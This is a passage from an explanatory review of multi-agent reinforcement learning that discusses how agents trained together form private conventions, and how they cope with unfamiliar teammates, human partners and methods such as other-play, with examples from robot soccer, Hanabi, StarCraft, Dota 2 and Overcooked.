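TeamReg helped when the agents had to spread out but halved the score in the third task, the only one where their goals compete. An agent can also be predictable without responding to its teammates or helping them, for example by always standing still.

Roy and colleagues then tested the methods in a small part of Google Research Football, where three attackers try to score against one defender and a goalkeeper. The average return was 0.004 with MADDPG, 0.006 with TeamReg and 0.088 with CoachReg. The difference between MADDPG and TeamReg was well within the margin of error. Only the CoachReg team learned to score reliably enough for a clearly positive return, though it was still low.

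The gain from CoachReg suggests that agents learn better when they change their behaviour together. In the small tasks, the agents usually selected the same mode even after the coach was removed. This is evidence of coordination, but the agents may have matched because they saw similar situations rather than because they were responding to each other.

### From simulation to robots

Robot soccer now includes large teams, but their teamwork isn't necessarily learned. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that won several competitions in the Middle Division of the new Humanoid Soccer League in 2026. It normally played with three or five robots and also held demonstration matches with eleven. The developers emphasise how flexible its tactics are. These tactics come from a behaviour architecture based partly on ideas from older leagues with eleven players. A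 robot in such a team may cover for a teammate because an engineer programmed it to, much as Stone and Veloso's players were programmed to change formation.

Work on learned humanoid skills still often involves one robot at a time. *SkillX* (2026) combines several soccer skills in a single policy but leaves teammates and opponents to future work, so it involves no messages between players.

Taourirte and Mia (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer*, trained simulated robots to play four against four. Their final system controlled the ball 89.1% of the time and had a passing accuracy of 92.3%. High accuracy may mean that teammates move into good positions or that players attempt only easy passes. The system simplifies the game by treating the other players as an average, which contains less information about where any one teammate is.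 This makes it more important to test whether a player responds to a particular teammate. The abstracts of this paper and the B-Human paper mention no messages between the players.

Real robots have also used learned teamwork. In *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained four-legged robots in simulation and had two of them attack against one defender on a 10 by 8 metre field. The robots first learned to walk, dribble and kick. Teammates then shared a second policy, which learned to make a decision five times a second: use one of these skills or stop, and in which of eight directions. This policy was rewarded for goals, moving the ball forwards, avoiding collisions and staying on the field, but not specifically for cooperation.

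The policy receives the positions of the ball, the goals and the other robots relative to the robot it controls, and it has no input or output for learned messages. The robots play without a central planner or external cameras, and each works out its own location, so it must get its teammates' positions from its laser sensor or by radio. A radio link would be a message channel even if it carried only positions.

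Individual skills greatly affected the results. Against an opponent that didn't move, the full system won 98.3% of 1,000 games, while a single policy trained to control the joints directly won 37.5%. Without the kicking skill, some training runs never produced a goal.

Su and colleagues report that the attacker learned to either pass or run with the ball, depending on the ball's position and the defender's reaction. In one match between the real robots, one attacker passed to the other, which scored. But an attacker could choose well by watching only the defender, kicking the ball to the other side if the defender comes close and otherwise running with it. To test whether the attacker also takes its teammate into account, the researchers could keep the ball and the defender in the same places and start the teammate on different sides.

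## How do teams trained together come to depend on private conventions?

A soccer-playing agent can respond well to the teammates it trained with and badly to everyone else. Suppose its usual teammate always runs to the nearer goalpost when the agent gets the ball on the wing. Training will then favour a pass to the nearer post, and that pass will reach nobody if a new teammate runs to the farther one. The agent has learned a private convention, which is shared only by agents from the same training run.

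Researchers look for private conventions with cross-play, a test in which agents from separate training runs play on the same team. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual measure:

gap = average score with own copies − average score with agents from other runs

A large gap between how well agents play with their own copies and how well they play with strangers suggests that they rely on habits that only their training partners have.

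### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show the problem in a very small game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing.

A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, and accidents early in training determine which one. Suppose the right player pulls lever 3 in 12% of games, and lever 7 and the odd lever in 10% each. The left player then earns an average of 0.12 by pulling lever 3, 0.10 by pulling lever 7 and 0.09 by pulling the odd lever. The algorithm makes the left player pull lever 3 more often, which makes lever 3 more rewarding for the right player too. This continues until both players always pull it.

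If each run is equally likely to end on any of the nine levers, two players from separate runs match with probability 1/9 and receive 0.11 on average. They would have received 0.9 if both had pulled the odd lever. It is the only lever that strangers can single out from the rules, because nothing distinguishes the other nine from one another. When Hu and colleagues ran the game with 30 random starts, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

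Self-play doesn't discourage such choices, because it maximises only the pair's score with each other. The pair scores 1 for matching on any of the nine levers and 0.9 for matching on the odd one, so more effective training makes them less likely to settle on the odd lever. One player can't fix this alone, because pulling the odd lever scores nothing when its partner always pulls lever 3.

A mismatch can also score below zero. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, describe a game with three actions. Two players receive 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, but −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, they receive 1. Self-play pairs that reach the best score settle on the first or second action. When players from many such separate runs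 are paired with each other, half the pairs score 2 and half score −2, for an average of 0. A player that always chose the third action would score 1 with any partner.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. Write J(π, π′) for the average score when policies π and π′ play together. They share a convention if

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

where ε is a small allowance. In other words, the two play together almost as well as the weaker one plays with its own copy. If their joint score falls short of that level by some larger amount δ, they follow different conventions. A player that always pulls lever 3 and one that always pulls lever 7 each score 1 with their own copies and 0 together, so their self-play scores give no warning.

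### Hints with a second meaning

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Each player can see everyone's cards except its own. A player can give a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand, but each hint uses up a token from a limited shared supply. The game ends once the team has played three cards out of order.

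Agents that train together can give these hints a second meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a teammate play its leftmost card. A teammate from another training run is told which of its cards are blue, but has no reason to play its leftmost card.

Hu and colleagues measured how much self-play agents depend on such codes. They trained twelve agents with a method called SAD, using four network designs and three runs of each. They trained another twelve with an extra task, which was to predict whether each card could be played or discarded. Every agent then played with its own copy and with the other eleven agents trained by the same method:

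| Method | With own copy | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but very poorly with one another. In one badly matched pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner had learned to respond to that hint by playing its second card.

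The two methods score almost the same in self-play but differ by about 15 points in cross-play, so agents don't need to depend so heavily on private codes to play Hanabi well. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task helped because it encouraged agents to act on solid information about the cards. One badly matched agent accounts for a good part of the second method's gap.

These pairs often differed in network design as well as in their random start. Hu and colleagues also report results for published self-play agents that differed only in their random start. The one they selected scored 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 with the others. This gap is much smaller, but they had chosen that agent for its good cross-play.

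The size of the gap also depends on the training settings. Forkel and colleagues got nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi from an ordinary self-play algorithm by giving agents a much larger bonus for varying their actions during training. Programs that draw on the same knowledge can also avoid the problem. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) found that game-playing policies written by different AI coding agents were largely compatible, including in Hanabi.

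Cross-play could still underestimate the problem, because agents from separate runs of one laboratory's code may resemble each other more than agents from two laboratories would. Wolski and colleagues checked this in Yokai, another cooperative game. They made 22 versions of a training program, kept the 11 that produced competent agents, and ran each eight times. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, so separate runs were a fair substitute for separately written programs. However, they tested only one training method, which was designed to avoid private conventions.

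### Winning by the clock

In Hanabi, agents at least respond to what their teammates do. Agents in some other games can coordinate without observing their teammates at all.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of 14 battles in which a separate learning agent controls each soldier and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The agents can't send each other messages. To win, they often have to focus fire, which means several soldiers attack one enemy until it dies and then move on to the next.

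In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the time since the start of the battle and their own identifying number. The agents could not see their teammates, their enemies or their own health. Overall they did significantly worse than agents with normal inputs, but they won just as often in several battles and still had high win rates in others. At least one of two standard algorithms taught them a good policy in all but four battles.

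Such agents can coordinate by following a memorised schedule. In an invented example, soldiers 1 to 5 fire at the second enemy from step 20 to step 26, then all turn to the third. The schedule works because the same soldiers start every battle in the same places, and the battles unfold in much the same way. The soldiers use the clock to decide when to change targets, much as Stone and Veloso's players used the score and the time remaining to decide when to change formation.

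Ellis and colleagues also examined agents that had trained with normal inputs. They tested how well another network could reproduce the training system's estimates of the team's future reward when given only the time elapsed in the battle. For most of a battle, its error was 5–10% of the average estimate, so observing the battle added little to those estimates. This shows that the agents had little need to respond to what they saw in these battles, though it doesn't prove that they ignored it.

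A schedule is also a private convention. A soldier from another run might have learned to attack the third enemy first, and it would keep doing so while its new teammates attacked the second. The experiment measured the win rates of whole teams, so it doesn't show how much such a mismatch would lower them.

SMACv2, the new version of the benchmark, chooses the soldiers and their starting positions at random for each battle. Agents can therefore no longer rely on the clock alone and have to use information about their allies and enemies. The capture-the-flag agents faced a similar requirement because they played on newly generated maps.

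### Left-hand and right-hand traffic

Private conventions can also arise in games about movement. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) put ten agents on a grid of roads. Each agent could see its goal and any nearby agents. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right.

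Both kinds of group did well by themselves. When the researchers moved one agent into a group with the other convention, it earned less. The agent had learned to drive, but on the wrong side for its new group, and it could not have learned from its training which side its future neighbours would use.

With two equally likely conventions, agents from separate runs would match about half the time. With more possible conventions, they would match much less often. In another of their games, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to. Even if each landmark gets a single symbol of its own, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, and pairs from separate runs did poorly.

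Groups can also differ because one has found a better way to play. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's third game, two agents could collect plants worth 1 each or catch a stag together for 5 each. An agent that went for the stag alone got nothing, so ordinary training never produced a pair that hunted. The researchers had to change the rewards to produce hunters. When paired with a hunter, an ordinarily trained agent failed to cooperate, although both would have earned more by hunting together.

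### How habits become conventions

None of these groups had to negotiate its convention. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied how conventions can form without negotiation in a group of 24 agents. Each agent had its own network, which learned only from that agent's experience. The learning was model-free, meaning the agents did not plan ahead using a model of the game. Köster and colleagues compare this kind of learning to forming a habit.

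The agents shared a field of berries in five colours. Each agent earned a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other, and could replant unripe berries in a different colour. Berries ripened faster when there were more of the same colour, so everyone could eat more if the group concentrated on one. But agents with different favourites would earn the most from different colours.

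In one long experiment, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. At first, each group planted its own colour. As red berries spread, planting red became more rewarding for everyone. The agents that preferred blue began to plant red as well, and those that preferred yellow followed later. This is the same feedback as in the lever game, where each player's choice makes that choice better for the other. However, red had the most supporters from the start, so the outcome was not arbitrary.

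The group fell short of the best possible outcome. Even when all 24 agents liked the same colour, they didn't fill the field with it. Once about 58% of the berries were that colour, each agent did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

Köster and colleagues point out that habits are slow to change when circumstances do. They use David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who find a common rhythm by trial and error and must find a new one if the wind changes. Adjusting is harder for a trained game-playing team if its networks stay fixed during matches, because it can then adapt to a new teammate only if its policy already includes a suitable response.

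### Do physical games leave less room for private codes?

In Dota 2, capture the flag and soccer, the situation often gives agents a reason to prefer one action, while many choices in the lever game are arbitrary. When the ball is near the left player, that player can reach it more easily than a teammate farther away, whichever training run the player came from. An agent from any run can see that a flag carrier needs to get home. In Hanabi, nothing about a blue card makes "play your leftmost card" a natural response.

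Some choices still have several equally good options. Two soccer players may be equally far from the ball, and two Dota 2 heroes may both be able to freeze an enemy when one freeze is enough. The traffic game also has visible goals and harmful collisions, yet its agents still formed incompatible groups. How much private conventions matter depends on how often the game leaves such choices open and how much a mismatch hurts the team.

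Real streets provide more guidance than Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play on city maps that included the direction of traffic. Each car observed its own state, nearby vehicles and the road. A policy trained on human driving in Boston reached its goal in only 42% of test scenarios in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the other side of the road. After self-play on Singapore's map, it succeeded in over 90%.

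The map determines which side of the road the cars drive on, so separate training runs have no reason to split into left-hand and right-hand groups. Training also penalised departures from the policy learned from human drivers, which gives separate runs another source of shared habits. But all the cars in a run shared one policy during training, and a high success rate doesn't show how well they would drive among cars from another run.

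*IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) tested agents with unfamiliar teammates and found little sign of private conventions. The teams combined different kinds of agents in a benchmark called HeMAC. Agents trained with ordinary self-play coped with new teammates about as well as agents trained with a more complex method that kept changing their teammates. The paper limits this conclusion to HeMAC.

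### A stranger in a team of five

In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result from a five-against-five battle game they built. A team earns points by killing opponents and needs 20 to win. Each team has a Priest who heals teammates, a Warrior who reduces the damage that nearby teammates take, a Mage who increases the damage they do, a Hunter and a Rogue. Agents move, choose targets and use abilities, and each agent can see whatever its teammates see.

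The researchers took the strongest of six learned teams, whose agents had trained only with copies of themselves. They replaced one agent at a time with an agent of the same class from one of the other five teams. Each of the 25 mixed teams played 1,800 games. The replacement worsened the team's result in 24 of the 25 cases, by 0.8 to 7.2 points per game. Four replacements turned the winning team into one that lost more games than it won.

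The other four agents did not adapt. On average, they stood within 0.12 map units of their usual positions, on a map 20 units long. Adjusted for damage taken, the Priest's healing was worse for 19 of the 20 newcomers in other roles than for the agents they replaced. The farther a newcomer stood from its teammates, the more points the team tended to lose.

Hawili and colleagues attribute the losses to conventions that outsiders don't share. But all the newcomers came from lower-rated teams, so weaker individual play may explain some of the losses. Standing close together also has a practical benefit in this game, because the Priest, Warrior and Mage can help only teammates within a certain distance, and stronger teams generally stood closer together. A newcomer that stays far away may therefore be playing badly rather than following a different convention.

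The test would separate these explanations better if the newcomer came from another run of the winning method. If the newcomer played as well with its own team as the agent it replaced did with theirs, a loss in the mixed team would be much better evidence of a private convention.

### Putting OpenAI's two teams together

OpenAI trained two strong Dota 2 teams in separate runs, OpenAI Five and a repeat run called Rerun. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. This result shows that Rerun was stronger, but it doesn't show whether the two teams had the same conventions, because a hero can beat an opponent without being able to work with it as a teammate.

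A mixed team of two Rerun heroes and three OpenAI Five heroes could test this by playing against a full OpenAI Five team. Two full OpenAI Five teams should each win half their games, and the mixed team has two heroes from a stronger system, so if it won fewer than half, its heroes would probably be getting in each other's way. If it won more than half, private conventions might still be hurting its play, but by less than the stronger heroes were improving it.

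The copies of the final network pool some of their internal numbers, which complicates testing a mixed team. Networks from separate runs may use the same position in a list of numbers for different information, so pooling could disrupt the play of all five heroes. The mixed team might then fail even if its heroes had compatible styles of play. Researchers could let each hero pool numbers only with heroes from its own run, after first measuring how much the reduced pooling hurts an unmixed team.

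The training gives reasons to expect some dependence on familiar teammates. Older versions of the network appeared in a fifth of the training games, but only as opponents. The heroes also changed their whole strategy when their teammates were misusing buyback. On the other hand, heroes were chosen at random, so the network could not rely on one fixed group of five. Rerun also used the same reward table and hand-written item purchases as OpenAI Five, which would push both towards similar habits.

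The evidence from capture the flag is more direct. Jaderberg and colleagues' agents played some evaluation matches alongside agents from other training runs and still won more often than humans did. That would have been difficult if they had depended heavily on private conventions, though their speed and accuracy could have made up for some lost coordination. It is more informative to compare the agents' results with unfamiliar teammates to their results with teammates from their own population.

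The humanoid soccer players would suit such a test, because Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations and every team consisted of two copies of one agent. Researchers could repeat the staged pass with a passer from one population and a receiver from another. If the passer still kicked towards the receiver's side 60% of the time, its response to the receiver's position would have carried over to an unfamiliar teammate. The receiver might still miss more of these passes than a familiar teammate would, if it had learned to run somewhere other than where the passer usually sends the ball.

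## What happens when a teammate is a stranger?

A stranger may be an agent from another training run, a robot from another laboratory or a person. Researchers use the term "ad hoc teamwork" for joining unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. Agents that trained only with each other have sometimes done this well enough to surprise their developers, but in other games they have mostly hindered their new teammates.

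### Forty people in random pairs

Jaderberg and colleagues ran a capture-the-flag tournament for 40 people with experience of first-person video games. After two games against scripted bots, each person played seven games in teams of two. A program picked teammates and opponents at random from the other people, the full agents and weaker agents that lacked the slow memory layer. All the mazes were new. The players didn't know which characters were agents, and the rules barred them from communicating.

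On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of full agents. The only people who beat two full agents had an agent as their teammate, and these mixed pairs had only a 5% chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues took the mixed pairs' wins as a sign that the agents could cooperate with teammates they had never met.

But a mixed pair should do better than a pair of people anyway, because it has one more strong player. The tournament's rating system gives a rough idea of how much that explains. It gives every player a rating and adds up the ratings on each side:

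chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the team's total rating minus the opponents' total. A 5% chance of winning corresponds to a d of about −511. A mixed pair and a pair of agents differ by one player, so 511 points would be the gap between one person and one agent. For two people the gap doubles to 1,022 points, and their chance of beating two agents falls to about 0.3%. At those odds, it would be normal for pairs of people to win no games. The result is therefore about what we would expect if the players' skills added up and the agents worked as well with people as with each other.

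To allow for how well two particular players suit each other, the system would need an extra term for each pair:

team strength = s₁ + s₂ + c₁₂

The first two terms are the players' individual skills. The third is positive if they play better together than their skills suggest, and negative if they play worse. If agents were slightly worse partners for people than for other agents, part of that effect would show up as lower ratings for the people. The tournament also provided little data to estimate the third term, since 40 people playing seven games each filled only 280 places, spread over many different line-ups.

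When *Science* published the work in 2019, Jaderberg and colleagues announced that participants had rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but they gave no figures. The human teammates were at a disadvantage because they couldn't talk, which is how people usually show that they are cooperating. A teammate that keeps capturing flags may also seem collaborative just because the team is scoring.

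Even the agents with delayed images contributed a lot to their teams through their own play. When they played alongside people, they captured, picked up and recovered more flags than strong human players did, and tagged about as many opponents.

### Humans among OpenAI Five's heroes

At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG in April 2019, OpenAI presented a cooperative mode that let people control some of the heroes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes the showcase teams as well-known Dota 2 figures playing with three bots. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* reports that the mode was at first open only to people who had attended the event. According to WIN.gg, 18,689 people played in cooperative mode over the following days, more than the 15,019 who played against the system.

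OpenAI claimed only that the system had "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". Its developers had considered a mixed match for the 2018 world championship but assumed the system would need special training, and they were very surprised at how well the existing network did. They reported that testers felt supported by the bots, learned from them and generally had fun.

The Dota 2 commentator Sheever said of Viper, a hero the AI controlled on her team, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point". She added that Viper seemed to trust that she knew what she was doing, and that she didn't. The sacrifice could be the selfless play that team spirit rewards, or a mistake that comes from training with copies of the same network. A copy starts a fight for much the same reasons that would make its teammates join in, so joining is usually right. A person may start the same fight by misjudging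 it, and a hero that joins then dies without helping the team.

The World Economic Forum's *An AI taught itself to play a video game* (2019) describes a mixed reaction among players. It also mentions a small change to the bots, which waited before choosing a hero so that their human teammates wouldn't feel rushed.

OpenAI published no scores for the mixed teams. The 99.4% win rate from the same days covers only games in which OpenAI Five controlled a whole team. Win rates would not have helped much if both sides included bots, because one of the two mixed teams wins every game. In a controlled test, the same people would play against a fixed opponent with different kinds of teammates of about equal strength. OpenAI also didn't report how the heroes' networks pooled numbers when people controlled some of the heroes, or whether it made a difference.

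### Robots that meet on the field

RoboCup, an annual robotics competition, has tested teams of strangers more systematically. In its Standard Platform League, every team uses the same model of small humanoid robot, so the teams compete on software. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes five-against-five games in which the organisers mixed robots from different teams. In 2014 and 2015, they aimed to have all ten robots on the field come from different teams. They announced the line-ups between half an hour and several hours before each match and told participants not to agree on anything in advance.

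Engineers had programmed these robots, so their difficulties with strangers are only indirect evidence about self-play. The robots could also send each other messages over a wireless network. But they faced the same basic problem as a trained agent on a new team, because each had been built to play with copies of itself.

| | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot entries | 6 | 23 | 27 |
| Games | 4 | 15 | 19 |
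| Correlation between ranks in the drop-in and main competitions | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Best five drop-in robots against the main champion | – | Lost 4–2 | Lost 5–0 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the teams finished in the same order in both competitions, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The 2013 figure is based on only six teams. In the two years with more teams, doing well at ordinary robot soccer was only weakly related to doing well with strangers as teammates. In both of those years, the team from the University of New South Wales won the main competition and came ninth in the drop-in competition.

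The champion's robot may still have been a good teammate that drew weak partners. All the robots on a team share the same result, so the organisers also had human judges rate each robot for things like passing, positioning and not pushing its own teammates. In 2014 the judges gave the champion's robot the second-highest average. It finished ninth because its teams conceded slightly more goals than they scored, over only six scheduled games. The judges' scores are not very reliable either, as Genter and colleagues admit that judges were often confused about when to give points.

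MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014), in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, reduced the effect of chance on the rankings in two simulated leagues by replaying the contests many times. In the two-dimensional league, nine teams supplied two players each. A team called AUTMasterminds ranked last after seven games at the event, but third over 4,200 replayed games that covered every possible combination of teams.

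In the replay, WrightEagle, the winner of the main competition, came last of the nine teams. Mixed teams that included its players lost by an average of 6.2 goals, although WrightEagle playing as a full team beat MacAlpine and colleagues' own team by an average of 6.5. Its players were obviously capable, but their play depended on having the right teammates. MacAlpine and colleagues treated WrightEagle as an outlier and did not explain what went wrong. Among the other teams, those that were better at ordinary soccer tended to do better with strangers too.

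The organisers reduced the teams to seven players to make the teammates real strangers. Most teams in the two-dimensional league had built their software on the same published code, which included default formations for eleven players. In games of eleven against eleven, players from different teams could have adopted the same formation without anyone having planned it.

### When the best plan is to ignore the others

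In the three-dimensional simulated league, MacAlpine and colleagues tried several versions of their player over 630 games. The standard version improved its teams' results by an average of 0.78 goals, while a version that dribbled and never kicked the ball improved them by 1.37. Their team had won the previous two world championships, so its player was probably better than most of its new teammates, and kicking the ball risked giving it to one of them.

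They also tested whether a player did better by choosing its role according to where its unfamiliar teammates were. In the two-dimensional league, this gave an average goal difference of 1.66, compared with 1.47 for a player with a fixed role, but the gap was hardly larger than the margin of error on either number. In the three-dimensional league, a similar system made the player's results worse.

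Large robots provide a more extreme example. *RoboCup 2019 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2019) reports that the team's robots won 31–7 on aggregate in six drop-in games. The paper presents these games as a demonstration of each robot's individual skill, and it attributes the seven goals conceded partly to the partner teams, which usually supplied a goalkeeper when a second field player would have been more useful. In 2023 the same team's robots played four three-against-three drop-in games, and *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) reports that their sides won 26–0 in total. NimbRo's own robots scored every goal, so the result reveals almost nothing about teamwork.

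Messages did not solve the problem. In the Standard Platform League, a robot could tell its teammates its position, where it thought the ball was and which role it intended to take. In 2014, eight of the 17 teams that described their strategies said they didn't accept everything their teammates sent. The next year the organisers required each robot to send at least 20 messages a minute, but they could not make teams use the messages they received. Seven of the 19 teams that explained how they handled messages ignored them all.

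Robots from the German team B-Human relied on a teammate's reports only after its reports about the ball had matched what they saw themselves several times, because a robot that is wrong about its own position also reports the ball in the wrong place. B-Human came first in the drop-in competition in 2013 and 2014 and second in 2015. However, the robot that came fifth in 2015 used no messages and just looked for the ball and kicked it.

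When the five best drop-in robots of 2015 played together against the main champion, several went for the ball at once, and none consistently stayed back to defend or moved up to attack. Genter and colleagues suggest that the robots' programmers had taught them to be wary of unreliable teammates, which left them unable to adjust to good ones. In 2014, a similar all-star team had scored twice against a champion that had conceded only one goal in its seven games in the main competition. One game a year is too little to tell whether such teams were getting worse.

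### Cooking with copies and with people

Self-play fails most clearly in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward for every delivery. They can see the whole kitchen but cannot send each other messages.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents for five such kitchens. In some, the cooks easily get in each other's way. In one, a counter separates the cooks, so neither can make soup alone. The agents trained either by self-play or in a population, and scored very well with partners from their own training. The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each person played with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The same agents scored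 much lower with people.

Some of that drop occurs because people are slower and make more mistakes than a trained agent, which has nothing to do with coordination. Carroll and colleagues could allow for this because they had also trained an agent with a partner that imitated recorded human play. That agent scored higher with people than the self-play agent did. Both kinds of agent were paired with people from the same pool, so human slowness can't explain the difference. The self-play agents played in a way that suited their copies but not people.

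Suppose an agent and its copy have learned to walk clockwise around a counter so that they never meet. A person who walks the other way will meet the agent head-on. If the agent has always had a partner that kept moving, it may just keep trying to go forward.

Carroll and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why self-play works better for beating people than for helping them. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect player has a guaranteed minimum result. If J is its average score, π its policy and σ the opponent's policy, then

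J(π, σ) ≥ v for every σ

where v is what it would get against a perfect opponent. An opponent who plays strangely can't push the score below v, and usually raises it. There is no such minimum when σ is a teammate. In the lever game, for instance, a perfectly sensible person who prefers another lever brings a self-play agent's score down to 0.

An agent can also score well with a person without cooperating much. In Overcooked, for example, two cooks can deliver plenty of soup while working separately. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured how far the two cooks relied on each other's actions, as when one uses an onion that the other left on the counter. They paired trained agents with people and with models of people. The agents earned high rewards, but the partners depended on each other very little, and the teams with the highest rewards did not necessarily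 cooperate the most.

### Hanabi players who disliked a capable partner

In Hanabi, players can't work separately like this, because they can't see their own cards and have to rely on their partner's hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two agents without telling them which was which. One, SmartBot, followed rules written by a programmer. The other had learned by Other-Play, the training method of Hu and colleagues, which is meant to keep agents from settling on arbitrary conventions.

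The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in their scores, but the people clearly preferred SmartBot. They rated it higher on almost every question about teamwork, trust and how well they understood their partner, and they generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

With only 29 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in score, so the two agents may not have been equally good partners. But the ratings matter in their own right. A Hanabi player has to work out why a partner chose a particular hint. If the hints seem pointless, the person has to guess or play safe, which is frustrating even when the final score is respectable. In capture the flag, a player can easily tell what a partner carrying the flag is doing. This may be why people in the two studies reached opposite opinions of their learned teammates, although the researchers also asked different questions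 and compared the agents with different alternatives.

### Why some strangers fit in

The games differ in how varied the agents' teammates were during training, in how much one strong player can do alone, and in how precisely teammates have to agree:

| Game | Usual teammates before the test | What one strong player can do alone | Need for exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Other agents from a population of 30, on changing maps | Capture many flags | Low |
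| Dota 2 | Copies of the same network, with changing heroes | Win some fights and collect gold | Moderate |
| Drop-in robot soccer | Robots with the same software | Sometimes score all the goals | Moderate |
| Overcooked | Copies or members of one population, in the same kitchen | Make soup in most kitchens | High in narrow kitchens |
| Hanabi | Copies, with training designed to avoid arbitrary conventions | Very little | High |

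How much a team loses when a teammate is a stranger probably depends a lot on what each player can do alone. In an invented example, an agent captures 20 flags by itself, and a teammate that fits in perfectly adds 4. If a stranger adds nothing, the team still captures 20, or 83% of its best score. In the lever game, a player earns nothing alone, so a mismatched team scores nothing. The capture-the-flag tournament was therefore a much easier test of coordination than Hanabi is. WrightEagle is an exception, because its players were individually strong in a game where that usually helps.

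Whether varied training partners help is harder to judge. The capture-the-flag agents changed teammates constantly and coped with strangers, which suggests that variety helps. But Carroll and colleagues' population agents also had several partners and still did badly with people. *Collaborating with humans without human data* suggests this is because training pushes agents to play the same way when everyone in the population shares the same reward, so they end up much like self-play agents.

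The capture-the-flag agents may have avoided this problem partly because they faced opponents, who could punish a predictable style, and partly because their maps kept changing. In Overcooked, each agent learned one kitchen and could settle into a fixed route. Nobody has tested these influences one at a time in the same game, so the current results don't justify crediting the capture-the-flag agents' success to the population alone.

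How precisely players must agree can also vary within a game. A soccer player might work very well with an unfamiliar teammate for most of a match but collide with them whenever the ball is loose, and an average score would mostly hide those failures.

People are also unusually good at adapting to unfamiliar teammates. The agents' networks stayed fixed in these tests, but a person could notice after a minute that the agent always walks clockwise and start doing the same. When a mixed team succeeds, the human's adjustments may therefore be part of the reason. Two agents from separate training runs don't have that help unless one of them has learned to adjust during play.

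## Can training prepare an agent for unfamiliar teammates?

Researchers call an agent's ability to play well with an independently trained teammate at their first meeting zero-shot coordination. Some training methods for this try to stop agents from forming private conventions. Others give an agent practice with varied teammates or situations. Most tests use Hanabi and Overcooked, which have no opponents.

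### Shuffling the labels

Other-play, Hu and colleagues' method, makes one change to self-play. Before each training game, a program randomly relabels the game's interchangeable parts, separately for each player. In Hanabi these are the five colours, which the rules treat alike, but not the numbers, whose order matters. The colours can be relabelled in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022).

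An agent might start using a blue hint to mean "play your leftmost card". Its partner, a copy of the same network, may receive that hint as red in one game and green in another. The hint gets the intended response in only about a fifth of games, so training does little to strengthen the habit.

Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two policies that learn together. Other-play maximises

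average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy under a relabelling. In the lever game, this leads both players to the odd lever.

Adding other-play to the SAD agents in Hanabi raised their average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For the agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable, the score rose from 17.65 to 22.07. In both cases, the agents' scores when playing with copies of themselves fell by less than 0.05 points.

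Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two agents. Their average score was 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the team with the other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks.

Shuffling removes only the codes that depend on a particular label. An agent can still treat a hint about *any* colour as "play your fifth card", as one of the other-play agents did.

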